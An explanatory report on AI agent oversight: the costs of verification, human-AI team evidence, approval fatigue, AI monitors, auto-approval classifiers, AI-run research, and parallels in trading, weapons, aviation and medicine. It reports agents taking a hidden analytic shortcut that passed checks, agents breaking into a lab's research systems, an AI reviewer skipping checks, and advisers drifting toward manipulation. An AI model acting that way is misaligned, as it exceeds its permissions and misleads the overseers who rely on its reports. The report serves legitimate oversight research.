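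*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), by an economist writing in a personal capacity, finds that when all firms check their AI agents more, rising wages undo part of the benefit. In the model, an agent divides computing capacity between useful work and raising a score that its owner doesn't care about, such as a test result. More checking pushes the agent towards useful work. But if all firms check more, they also want more workers to go with the extra useful AI work, and wages rise. That makes the useful work less profitable, and because the agent's objective includes profit as well as the score, part of the shift towards useful work is lost.

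Spending more on verification therefore doesn't necessarily raise human welfare in the model. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can raise it, because the shift lowers the risk of a loss to everyone and doesn't reduce useful production. No single firm has enough reason to make that shift, since each treats the shared risk as fixed.

### Does the human improve the result?

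All this assumes that the reviewer catches errors and adds few of her own. That stopped being true in advanced chess, where human slips had become a liability by about 2007. According to Gwern, the humans now contribute mostly before the game, by preparing openings for their programs. He suspects that airline pilots may have reached a similar point, because human error causes the overwhelming majority of accidents. But accident figures leave out the crashes that pilots prevented, so they can't show whether planes would be safer without pilots.

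*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest early evidence. It pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

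Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did better than the better of the two alone (0.19), but there were only 34 such comparisons and the gain could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

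What mattered most was who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in both of these:

| Task | Humans alone | AI alone | Together |
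|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In the bird task, human involvement cut the error rate from 27 per cent to 10. In the hotel review task, it raised the rate from 27 per cent to 31, so a firm would have been worse off having these people check the AI even if they had worked for nothing.

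Most of those systems predate today's language models, but the pattern has lasted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two was better alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and the experiments vary enormously, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, so the buyer may be more useful doing a separate part than repeating the AI's decision.

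People's advantage may also shrink as models learn more. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. They found that participants had probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. In a new experiment with GPT-4, participants grew more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but brought no overall advantage.

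Some evidence favours keeping people involved. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone. The people and the AI systems made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out. However, a group that combines several opinions is quite different from one tired person approving an AI's answer, and it costs more. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found tentative evidence that combinations did better where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Most of the experiments did not give participants this information.

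None of these averages directly measures how well reviewers prevent catastrophic mistakes, which is the purpose of safety review. Experiments that score accuracy usually count every mistake equally, but a buyer who wrongly rejects a few good orders may still be worth her salary if she stops one payment that would have bankrupted the company. The evidence does undermine the assumption that human approval improves ordinary decisions, and many firms will judge oversight by its effect on those decisions.

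### Approval without oversight

A firm can lose human oversight even if it keeps the approval step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents tend to cause this. An agent asks for permission so often that its user stops paying attention to what she is approving. It also produces a long record of its work faster than she can read it. And people tend to accept a machine's suggestion once they have seen it, even when it is wrong.

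The problem gets worse over time, because a buyer who no longer compares suppliers gradually loses the knowledge she needs to spot a bad order. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add a danger specific to systems that learn from human feedback. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which people then approve even less carefully.

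Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because users can judge a search result at leisure but must authorise an agent's actions in the middle of a plan. Their paper is a position paper, and part of its evidence comes from self-reports and older kinds of automation, so the size of the effect in agents is uncertain.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh followed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own routine work. (Passi also co-wrote the position paper.) In one test, the agent was supposed to average the results of every fruit fly to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off. Instead it used a single fly to represent the whole group, and by luck that fly was close to the average.

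The answer passed the laboratory's check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the steps, and their lead called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could have given a false result with other flies.

Reviewing the steps takes a long time, however. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed. Passi and Singh write that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

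They conclude that a pause button is useful to a reviewer only if she knows what the system can do, can see what it is doing and has real control over it. Without these, she mainly serves to take the blame. In the cost test, d is then close to zero, and the firm gets almost nothing for the $15 unless the law or an insurer requires a signature. The finding can therefore support either improving reviews or abolishing them, and abolishing them is cheaper.

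### Cheaper checking and what it misses

Firms can check an agent's work without reading all of it. The laboratory's lead researcher, for example, plots the positions of a fly's left and right legs. The lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes him a moment, but it would miss one error he worries about. When the agent moves data between two programming languages that start counting at different numbers, zero and one, it could shift every label by a single video frame, and the plot would still look right.

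Sampling is the simplest way to save time. If the furniture maker's buyer checks one order in twenty, chosen at random, she can cover all 800 orders a day with 40 reviews, and her average time per order falls to 30 seconds. With an AI that takes 36 seconds per order, dropping the remaining checks would make the process only 1.8 times as fast, compared with 18 times when she checked every order. This removes much of the pressure to end human review, though the pressure would return if the AI became another ten times faster.

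Sampling works well for common errors that the company can correct later, but poorly for rare ones. Suppose one order in 1,000 contains a particular fault, and the buyer checks a random 5 per cent of orders and catches half the errors in them. Out of 10,000 orders, ten will be faulty, and the chance that she notices at least one is about 22 per cent. A single order that could ruin the company would have a 97.5 per cent chance of getting past her.

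Risk tiers focus human review on the tasks where mistakes could cause the largest losses. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that agents review most software, while people approve high-risk changes, unfamiliar designs and code that falls under regulation. This follows from the cost test, since review is worthwhile when L is large. The furniture maker's rule that the buyer approves only orders above 10,000 euros also creates a risk tier. Under that rule, nobody would notice if the system overpaid by 50 euros on each of 1,000 smaller orders. A goal-directed planner might also split a 12,000-euro order in two, simply because small orders go through sooner. Somebody also has to sort tasks into tiers, and if the AI does it, the AI decides which tasks people see.

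A company can also set limits in advance, such as a monthly budget or a list of permitted suppliers, and let software enforce them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) notes that this may be the only workable control when a system runs too fast for people or when people cost too much. It works for a car's fuel injection, where engineers know nearly everything that the injector can do. But limits can replace human judgement entirely only if someone has foreseen every situation in which they should apply, which is much harder for an agent that works across many programs and websites.

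AI monitors could read everything at machine speed. If the purchasing system makes errors in 2 per cent of orders and a monitor misses one error in ten, 0.2 per cent of orders go out wrong. Three such monitors would reduce this to 0.002 per cent if their mistakes were independent. But if one error in twenty is of a kind that every such monitor misses, at least 0.1 per cent of orders will go out wrong, however many monitors the company adds. *Beyond Code Generation* discusses what independent evidence remains when one model writes a code change and another approves it. It proposes requiring different kinds of evidence for risky changes, including tests written by people, automatic security checks and a trial release to a few users.

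Using AI monitors also takes money and time, and they can skimp on effort much as people do. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed financial figures that another AI had drafted, and its instructions gave the error rate and the cost of checking. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5 per cent, where checking everything and checking nothing cost about the same, it checked every line in 54 per cent of reviews. In another part of the test, a weaker model with a reviewer made no more errors than a stronger model working alone, but cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

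Catalini and colleagues warn that AI monitors can create false confidence, because a larger share of work counts as verified while errors that both models miss still get through. Human spot checks could reveal some of those errors. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them, and having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. For the furniture maker, this last practice would mean paying its buyer to choose timber suppliers herself occasionally, even though the system does it faster.

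## Are firms and armed forces in fact taking humans out of the loop?

If the furniture maker's purchasing system gets better at choosing suppliers, the company may use it for more orders and still have the buyer approve every one. Reports on AI agents often conflate three developments: agents can do more, people use them more, and people approve fewer of their actions. Only the last takes a human out of the loop, and it is the hardest to find figures for.

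### Agents that can change things

An agent can affect other software only through its connections to it. Since November 2024, developers have published many such connections under a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Each is a single function, such as reading a calendar or sending an email. (Developers call these functions "tools", a term unrelated to "tool AI".) Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 of these functions from public sources, mainly the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. As a check, fourteen people each labelled 100 functions, and they agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time.

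Only 36 per cent of the published functions change anything, but their share of downloads rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. This was mainly because of general-purpose functions such as control of a web browser. Among functions from registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent. The number of packages that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

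These figures have some weaknesses. Stein had download counts for only a fifth of the packages, and people may have downloaded some of those only to try them out. Software development accounted for 90 per cent of downloads, so the trend may not hold for other office work.

An agent that can take actions may still be supervised, since a company could require a person to approve every payment. The study therefore shows only that agents can do more and that people use them more. Stein cites a survey of people who had deployed agents, in which 68 per cent restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human stepped in.

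### Programmers and the approval prompt

Software companies keep better records of when people approve an AI's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally needed its user's approval before running a command or changing a file, and the company can count how often users gave it. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with traces of programming agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

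In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much freedom users give an AI agent, parts of which appear in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, roughly the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. A few people were leaving the agent alone for much longer, while typical use barely changed.

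The long stretches lengthened steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic infers that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If that is right, users' growing trust explains the change better than gains in the agents' capabilities do.

New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with more than 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Both findings would make sense if experienced users have moved from approving the agent's actions (being in the loop) to watching it and interrupting when they want it to stop (being on the loop). Some of the difference could also arise because people who hate approval prompts are more likely to keep using the agent.

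In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for users who had not chosen another setting, at first only for individual subscribers and small teams, while large companies had to opt in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a second AI system, a classifier, that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In late October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow, extending auto mode beyond programming.

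Anthropic argues that people had already stopped reviewing properly. Users approved 97 per cent of the requests, and by June a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a programming task during which one request was replaced with an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier caught 89 per cent. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests.

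Human review looks even worse in the detailed results. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so keeping both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. But the testers were working on an unfamiliar project where nothing of their own could break, and a programmer whose own customer database is at risk may read more carefully. The same users who approve nearly every command also reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, so they apparently do review when there is something worth deciding.

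Anthropic's reasons for removing the prompts involve both reliability and competition. It says the classifier is safer than a typical user, and that business customers who adopted it complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Those customers weren't randomly assigned to use it, so the busiest teams may have adopted it first. Users who switched off all prompts did so because approval was tedious and slow. The classifier's reliability can't have been their reason, since that mode doesn't use it. For them, the new default adds a check, and the payroll company Gusto adopted it to stop its engineers from bypassing checks entirely.

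People also still review the results. Engineers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro review the finished code changes that the new mode produces. Anthropic itself recommends that people keep checking individual actions when an agent makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

### Agents in AI research

If competition removes human approval anywhere, the companies racing to build the most advanced AI should be among the first places to see it. OpenAI published figures on its own researchers in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It grouped the tasks that researchers gave to agents by how long a person would have needed, and estimated how often the agents finished them without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results:

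| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, so the rise may not be entirely due to better agents.

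These figures measure what agents can do without help. They suggest a reason to keep people involved, because an agent that finishes a third of its longer tasks unaided needs someone to tell the successes from the failures. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output.

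Use of AI agents has grown so much that nobody could watch every step. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days, or nearly 46 hours, per researcher per day in October. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Claude supplied some of the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

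AI now also does part of the supervision. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. Other software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look. It passes the 50 most serious, or about one in 2,000, to people, and AI deals with the rest.

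Both companies have strong reasons to continue. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. A company that returned to approving each step would presumably lose much of this speed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist was hoping at the same time that the industry would slow down. This fits the view that competition, and not just confidence in the agents, drives the pace.

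But OpenAI also restored restrictions when its agents proved unreliable. In July, after agents broke into some of its research systems, the company shut down the service in which it trained them and reopened it with tighter limits. In August it restricted its newest model, Astra, even further. Over the following week, the computing power used for training experiments with Astra fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved their work to other models. This offset about 85 per cent of the decline, so the total hardly fell.

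### Trading faster than people can react

Financial trading went through this change earlier, and the causes are clearer there. Dealers called market makers make money by offering to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Suppose a dealer offers to buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.02, and bad news then lowers the share's value to $9.90. Anyone who reacts before the dealer does can still sell to it at $10.00. The dealer then loses 10 cents a share, as much as it earns from buying and selling a share five times.

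A dealer who needs two seconds to approve each new price will repeatedly lose this way to computers that react within a few thousandths of a second. Slow approval wastes time at the furniture maker, but in this market rivals profit from it directly. Competition explains the change better than reliability does, because a dealer whose software never made a mistake but waited two seconds for approval would still have lost.

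Knight Capital was one of the largest market makers in American shares. On 1 August 2012 it began using new trading software, but a technician had copied it to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, an instruction meant for the new software set off an obsolete function that kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. Within about 45 minutes, Knight had sent millions of orders in response to 212 from its customers and lost $440 million.

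People were nominally on the loop throughout. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody had designed the emails as alarms and the staff did not usually read them. Once the staff noticed the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers send bad orders too.

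Since 2011, an American rule had required brokers with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks on orders before sending them, including limits on how much money a firm could put at risk. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the company $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule.

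Regulators also use circuit breakers, which pause trading. The United States introduced them for the whole market after the crash of 1987, and for single shares after May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Under rules that took effect in 2013, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. A fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 index normally stops the whole market for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020.

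Neither the automatic checks nor the pause brought back human approval of individual orders. The checks block bad orders as quickly as other software can send them. The pause gives people time to find out what has gone wrong, and it works because it applies to every firm. A firm that stopped alone for five minutes whenever prices moved strangely would lose business to its competitors.

### Weapons that leave seconds to decide

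Armed forces have used weapons with a human only on the loop for decades. The US Navy has carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, on its ships since 1980. In automatic mode, Phalanx finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles unless the crew stops it.

Ships' guns have an automatic mode because people may be too slow to approve each shot. Suppose a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 50 seconds, and at 900 metres a second it arrives in 17. An officer who needs ten seconds to judge each target can handle one fast missile but not four at once. The enemy sets this deadline, so a navy that insists on human approval for every shot may lose its ships. This competitive pressure is severe, but the autonomy it has produced is narrow. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode, and the gun only shoots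 at things flying towards the ship.

Delegation has also gone wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust it. Because the system had proved unreliable, the board recommended giving operators more control.

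Human approval does not guarantee a correct decision, either. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system showed it climbing.

Drones in Ukraine show that competition can also favour human-controlled weapons. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio, and both sides jam the signal. One solution is software that guides the drone over the last stretch without a pilot. Another is to send the pilot's signal through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind the drone, which radio jamming does not affect. The fibre limits the drone's range but keeps the pilot in control to the end, and both armies have adopted fibre-guided drones in large numbers.

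The United States is planning for far more unmanned weapons. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying expensive equipment with inexpensive drones. Fully establishing the command requires legislation.

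None of this shows who will approve strikes, since a pilot on the ground can authorise every shot an unmanned aircraft fires. The command is evidence of greater drone use, but it could also lead to less human approval of individual strikes, because cheap drones lose part of their advantage if each needs a trained pilot. A force with 10,000 drones and 1,000 pilots can fly them all at once only if each pilot handles ten. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, would not necessarily prevent a decline in human approval, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a human to approve each attack.

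In November 2024, however, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so even though a commander might have only minutes to respond to a nuclear attack, so time pressure does not always lead governments to hand decisions to AI. Both governments saw an interest in keeping people in charge because acting on a false alarm would be disastrous.

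### Where people still sign

Commercial aviation is the best-known industry in which people still work alongside capable automation. Autopilots handle most of a typical flight, yet airliners still carry two pilots, partly because removing one would save little. If a second pilot costs $300 an hour and the plane carries 150 passengers, each passenger pays $2 an hour for the added safety. Regulations also require every airline to use two pilots, so none can undercut the others by flying with one.

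The number of people can still fall. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who watched the engines and the fuel. Manufacturers automated the job, and by the 1980s most new models needed only two people in the cockpit. Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise. In 2025 a study for Europe's aviation regulator concluded that in current cockpits this could not be made as safe as flying with two pilots. Manufacturers proposed both changes because airlines wanted to save money, but regulators' approval depended on evidence about safety.

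Aviation also has a case in which people regained authority after a failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, software that relied on a single faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it. Before the planes returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, act only once each time it detects a problem, and never push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

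In medicine, a doctor still usually signs the diagnosis or prescription, even if software drafted it. This is partly because of law and liability, and partly because it is hard to prove that a system is safe without the doctor. One exception is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018. It looks for eye disease in people with diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients, and it detected 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease.

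The approval covered one diagnosis, and a positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist. Stein found a similar pattern among the functions available to agents. In high-stakes occupations, these functions mostly support the less consequential parts of the work. Medical ones, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Stein counted only public systems, and private ones may go further. These professions may also have preserved human approval better than human oversight.

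Competition among driverless taxi companies has rewarded Waymo, which removed the human driver, but whose cars were also reliable enough for it to keep its permits. Its rival Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost ground after an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which then dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. When Cruise returned to the roads in other cities in 2024, it put people back behind the wheel, and in December General Motors stopped funding the taxi service. Waymo carried on without drivers and expanded to more cities.

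## Could supervised or tool-like AI keep up?

Pilots and doctors still sign off on decisions largely because regulators and courts expect them to. Human control would be more secure if firms lost nothing by keeping it, and several researchers have argued that more limited AI systems could provide most of the benefits of autonomous agents.

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) pointed out that even a highly intelligent system need not pursue a goal. Programmers can write software that chooses actions without searching for the one that best achieves some outcome. He still expected developers to build goal-directed systems by default because they are economically efficient, so he wanted researchers to look for alternatives that are also efficient.

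Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, replied in the comments that goal-directed agents provide efficiency "for free". Developers of an alternative have to make it both efficient and safe, and competition may push them to change it until it resembles a goal-directed agent.

Shah answered that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient for that reason, which makes it easier for a safer system to compete. He accepted that developers might underestimate the danger or ignore it in a race, but he hoped to persuade them. Persuasion may not be enough, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an agent earns a company an extra $1 million a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so society would be better off without the agent. But if the company is worth $1 billion, its own expected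 loss is only $100,000 a year, so it gains by keeping the agent.

### Many bounded services

The best-known alternative is "comprehensive AI services", which the engineer Eric Drexler describes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Many systems would each perform a task with a limited purpose, budget and range of action. One service might run cancer experiments in a particular laboratory, while another writes up the results. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a single general agent could. Some services would be agents, but nobody would need an agent with broad, open-ended goals.

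The furniture maker could buy its timber this way. One service would get an hour of computing time each night to forecast demand for tables, another would compare suppliers' prices, and a third would draft this month's orders within a fixed budget and then stop. Having next year's timber would not help any of them with its task.

Drexler also expects competition to help. A service that spends time on anything outside its task costs more to run, so developers who select for performance will tend to eliminate such behaviour. That seems right for waste that visibly raises running costs. His argument is less reassuring if the extra activity improves the results developers measure, as it would if a purchasing service got cheaper timber by misleading suppliers.

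He gives engineering design as an example of work that needs intelligence but no general agent. A customer describes what she wants in ordinary language, and one component turns this into a technical specification. Others generate designs, simulate them and score the results. The furniture maker could test thousands of chair designs overnight and have its designer choose among the best five in the morning. The designer's judgement is part of the work, since the aim is a chair that people like, and asking for it once a day takes almost no time.

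### Setting goals and checking results from outside

Gwern's case for agents relied partly on the time that systems spend waiting for people. Drexler replies to this kind of argument in a chapter on AI research by distinguishing three roles for people. They can participate in the research, which may delay it. They can guide it by setting objectives and assessing results. They can also monitor what it produces and what resources it uses, and step in if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the research loop, so neither has to slow the research down.

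Suppose an automated laboratory tests one new training method an hour. If a researcher needs half an hour to approve each test, the laboratory completes 16 tests a day instead of 24. If she instead reads the results every Friday and sets the next week's goals, it completes all 24. But if each method builds on the last, a fault that appears just after she finishes reading could affect more than 160 tests before she looks again. Weekly guidance avoids the delay because she no longer checks each test, which also means she can't stop each mistake before it spreads. Monitoring could catch some mistakes sooner, though at that pace software would have to do most of it.

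The chapter covers only basic AI research, meaning work on algorithms and training methods. Drexler thinks people can let this research move fast because it need not affect the outside world directly, and he explicitly excludes systems that do. His argument therefore doesn't show that a trading firm or a navy can keep requiring human approval without falling behind.

Even in research, the separation has been incomplete. The agents that broke into some of OpenAI's research systems in July 2026 affected more than the experiments people had given them. Drexler's description of the human role has proved more accurate, since it resembles how Anthropic's researchers supervise the work that Claude leads.

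For decisions in the outside world, Drexler expects competition to push people to hand fast tactical decisions to AI, as in missile guidance and financial trading. In strategic decisions, quality matters more than speed, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Leaders can also take their time choosing a strategy that allows for a fast response. American nuclear strategy, for instance, took decades to develop but provides for immediate retaliation. By this reasoning, the furniture maker would let AI place its timber orders but would still decide whether to open a second factory.

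Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forcibly removes them. They could plausibly keep the right to decide, but a strategy approved in advance can give wide discretion to the system that carries it out. He suggests, for example, that approved strategies could allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances, which is when mistakes are likely to matter most.

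An adviser that writes the list of options can also influence the choice. Drexler proposes training AI advisers on how good a plan would be *if* the client adopted it, so that they gain nothing from persuading anyone. Suppose plan A would save 10,000 euros and the buyer has a 50 per cent chance of accepting it. Plan B would save only 8,000 euros but sounds better, so she has a 90 per cent chance of accepting it:

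| | Saving if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10,000 euros | 50% | 5,000 euros |
| Plan B | 8,000 euros | 90% | 7,200 euros |

If developers reward the adviser for actual savings, it will suggest plan B, and it could score higher still by learning to make its plans sound attractive. If they reward it for the saving in the first column, it will suggest plan A, and persuasion won't improve its score. Drexler warns that competition may still favour the adviser rewarded for actual savings, because developers earn more from advice that people like. So Wei Dai's worry about drift applies to tools too, because even an AI that never acts can come to steer its users if the market rewards it for that.

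### A chief executive made of four systems

Services that divide up a job can still act as an agent together. In one example from this debate, four systems automate a chief executive's long-term planning. The first forecasts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. The second generates plans that the first rates highly. The third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical. The fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to other systems.

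Together, the four search for plans that raise earnings, discard those the judges would reject and carry out the best of the rest, though none of them individually aims to maximise earnings within the law. The combination plans towards an outcome in the world, as a goal-directed agent does, and in this case the company deliberately built it that way.

This arrangement can also go wrong in the way an agent can. Suppose the second system writes 1,000 plans, of which 50 are illegal, and the third catches 98 per cent of the illegal ones. One illegal plan remains among 951. If breaking the law pays well, that plan may have the highest forecast profit, and the company will carry it out. A search for the most profitable plan tends to find illegal plans that the checker missed, even though none of the systems aims to break the law.

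The division still has an advantage, because it gives people places to intervene. Lawyers could take over the third job. The company could also remove the fourth system and have managers read the plans, which would turn the arrangement into a tool. But a lawyer who approves everything doesn't change the outcome, and the pressure to automate her job is the same as if the company had bought a single agent.

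### Services after language models

In 2023 Drexler revisited his model in light of large language models. He thought it had held up well in outline, since people were using AI for separate services such as translation, summarising and writing code. However, he had expected specialised systems to provide these services, and a single general model could now provide them all.

This weakened one of his arguments for services, which was that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of narrower systems. He conceded that language models undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He thought they would probably be built, but he knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent was more valuable than a team of systems with narrower tasks.

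The agents of 2026 partly resemble Drexler's services. When Claude Fable 5 produced its operating system, temporary sub-agents with narrow assignments presumably did most of the work. Companies also use separate systems to monitor their agents. But the limits that made Drexler's services safe are much looser for these agents. An agent that works for days and can change a company's files has far more resources and a far wider range of action than a service that drafts one order and stops.

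Drexler also relied on diverse systems checking one another. That protection is weaker if a company uses copies of one model as planner, worker and critic.

General models also make it easier to drift back to agents. The furniture maker could turn its order-drafting service into an agent by giving it a payment function and a longer time limit, without any new training. It might then add memory so the agent can learn from last month's orders. Each change is small and probably pays for itself. Drexler accepted in 2019 that a world with comprehensive services could easily build powerful general agents, but he also expected such a world to have advanced security services that could limit the damage.

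### A predictor with no stake in the answer

In the discussion of Shah's essay, Steven Byrnes suggested an AI that answers questions without modelling the effects of its own answers. He argued that such a system could not manipulate anyone, because manipulation requires predicting how people will react. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a related system called Scientist AI. It would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. People could use it for scientific research, for safer research on advanced AI, and as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions.

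Scientist AI is built around a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI* in which the Predictor puts the probability of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 at 0.05.

Chatbots learn to continue human text and then to please the people who rate their answers, and both kinds of training may teach them to pursue goals nobody intended. The Predictor would be trained differently. Its developers would first convert most of its training text into records of who said what. If a brochure claims that a supplier's timber is dry, the Predictor would learn only that the brochure makes this claim, and would estimate from all the evidence whether it is true.

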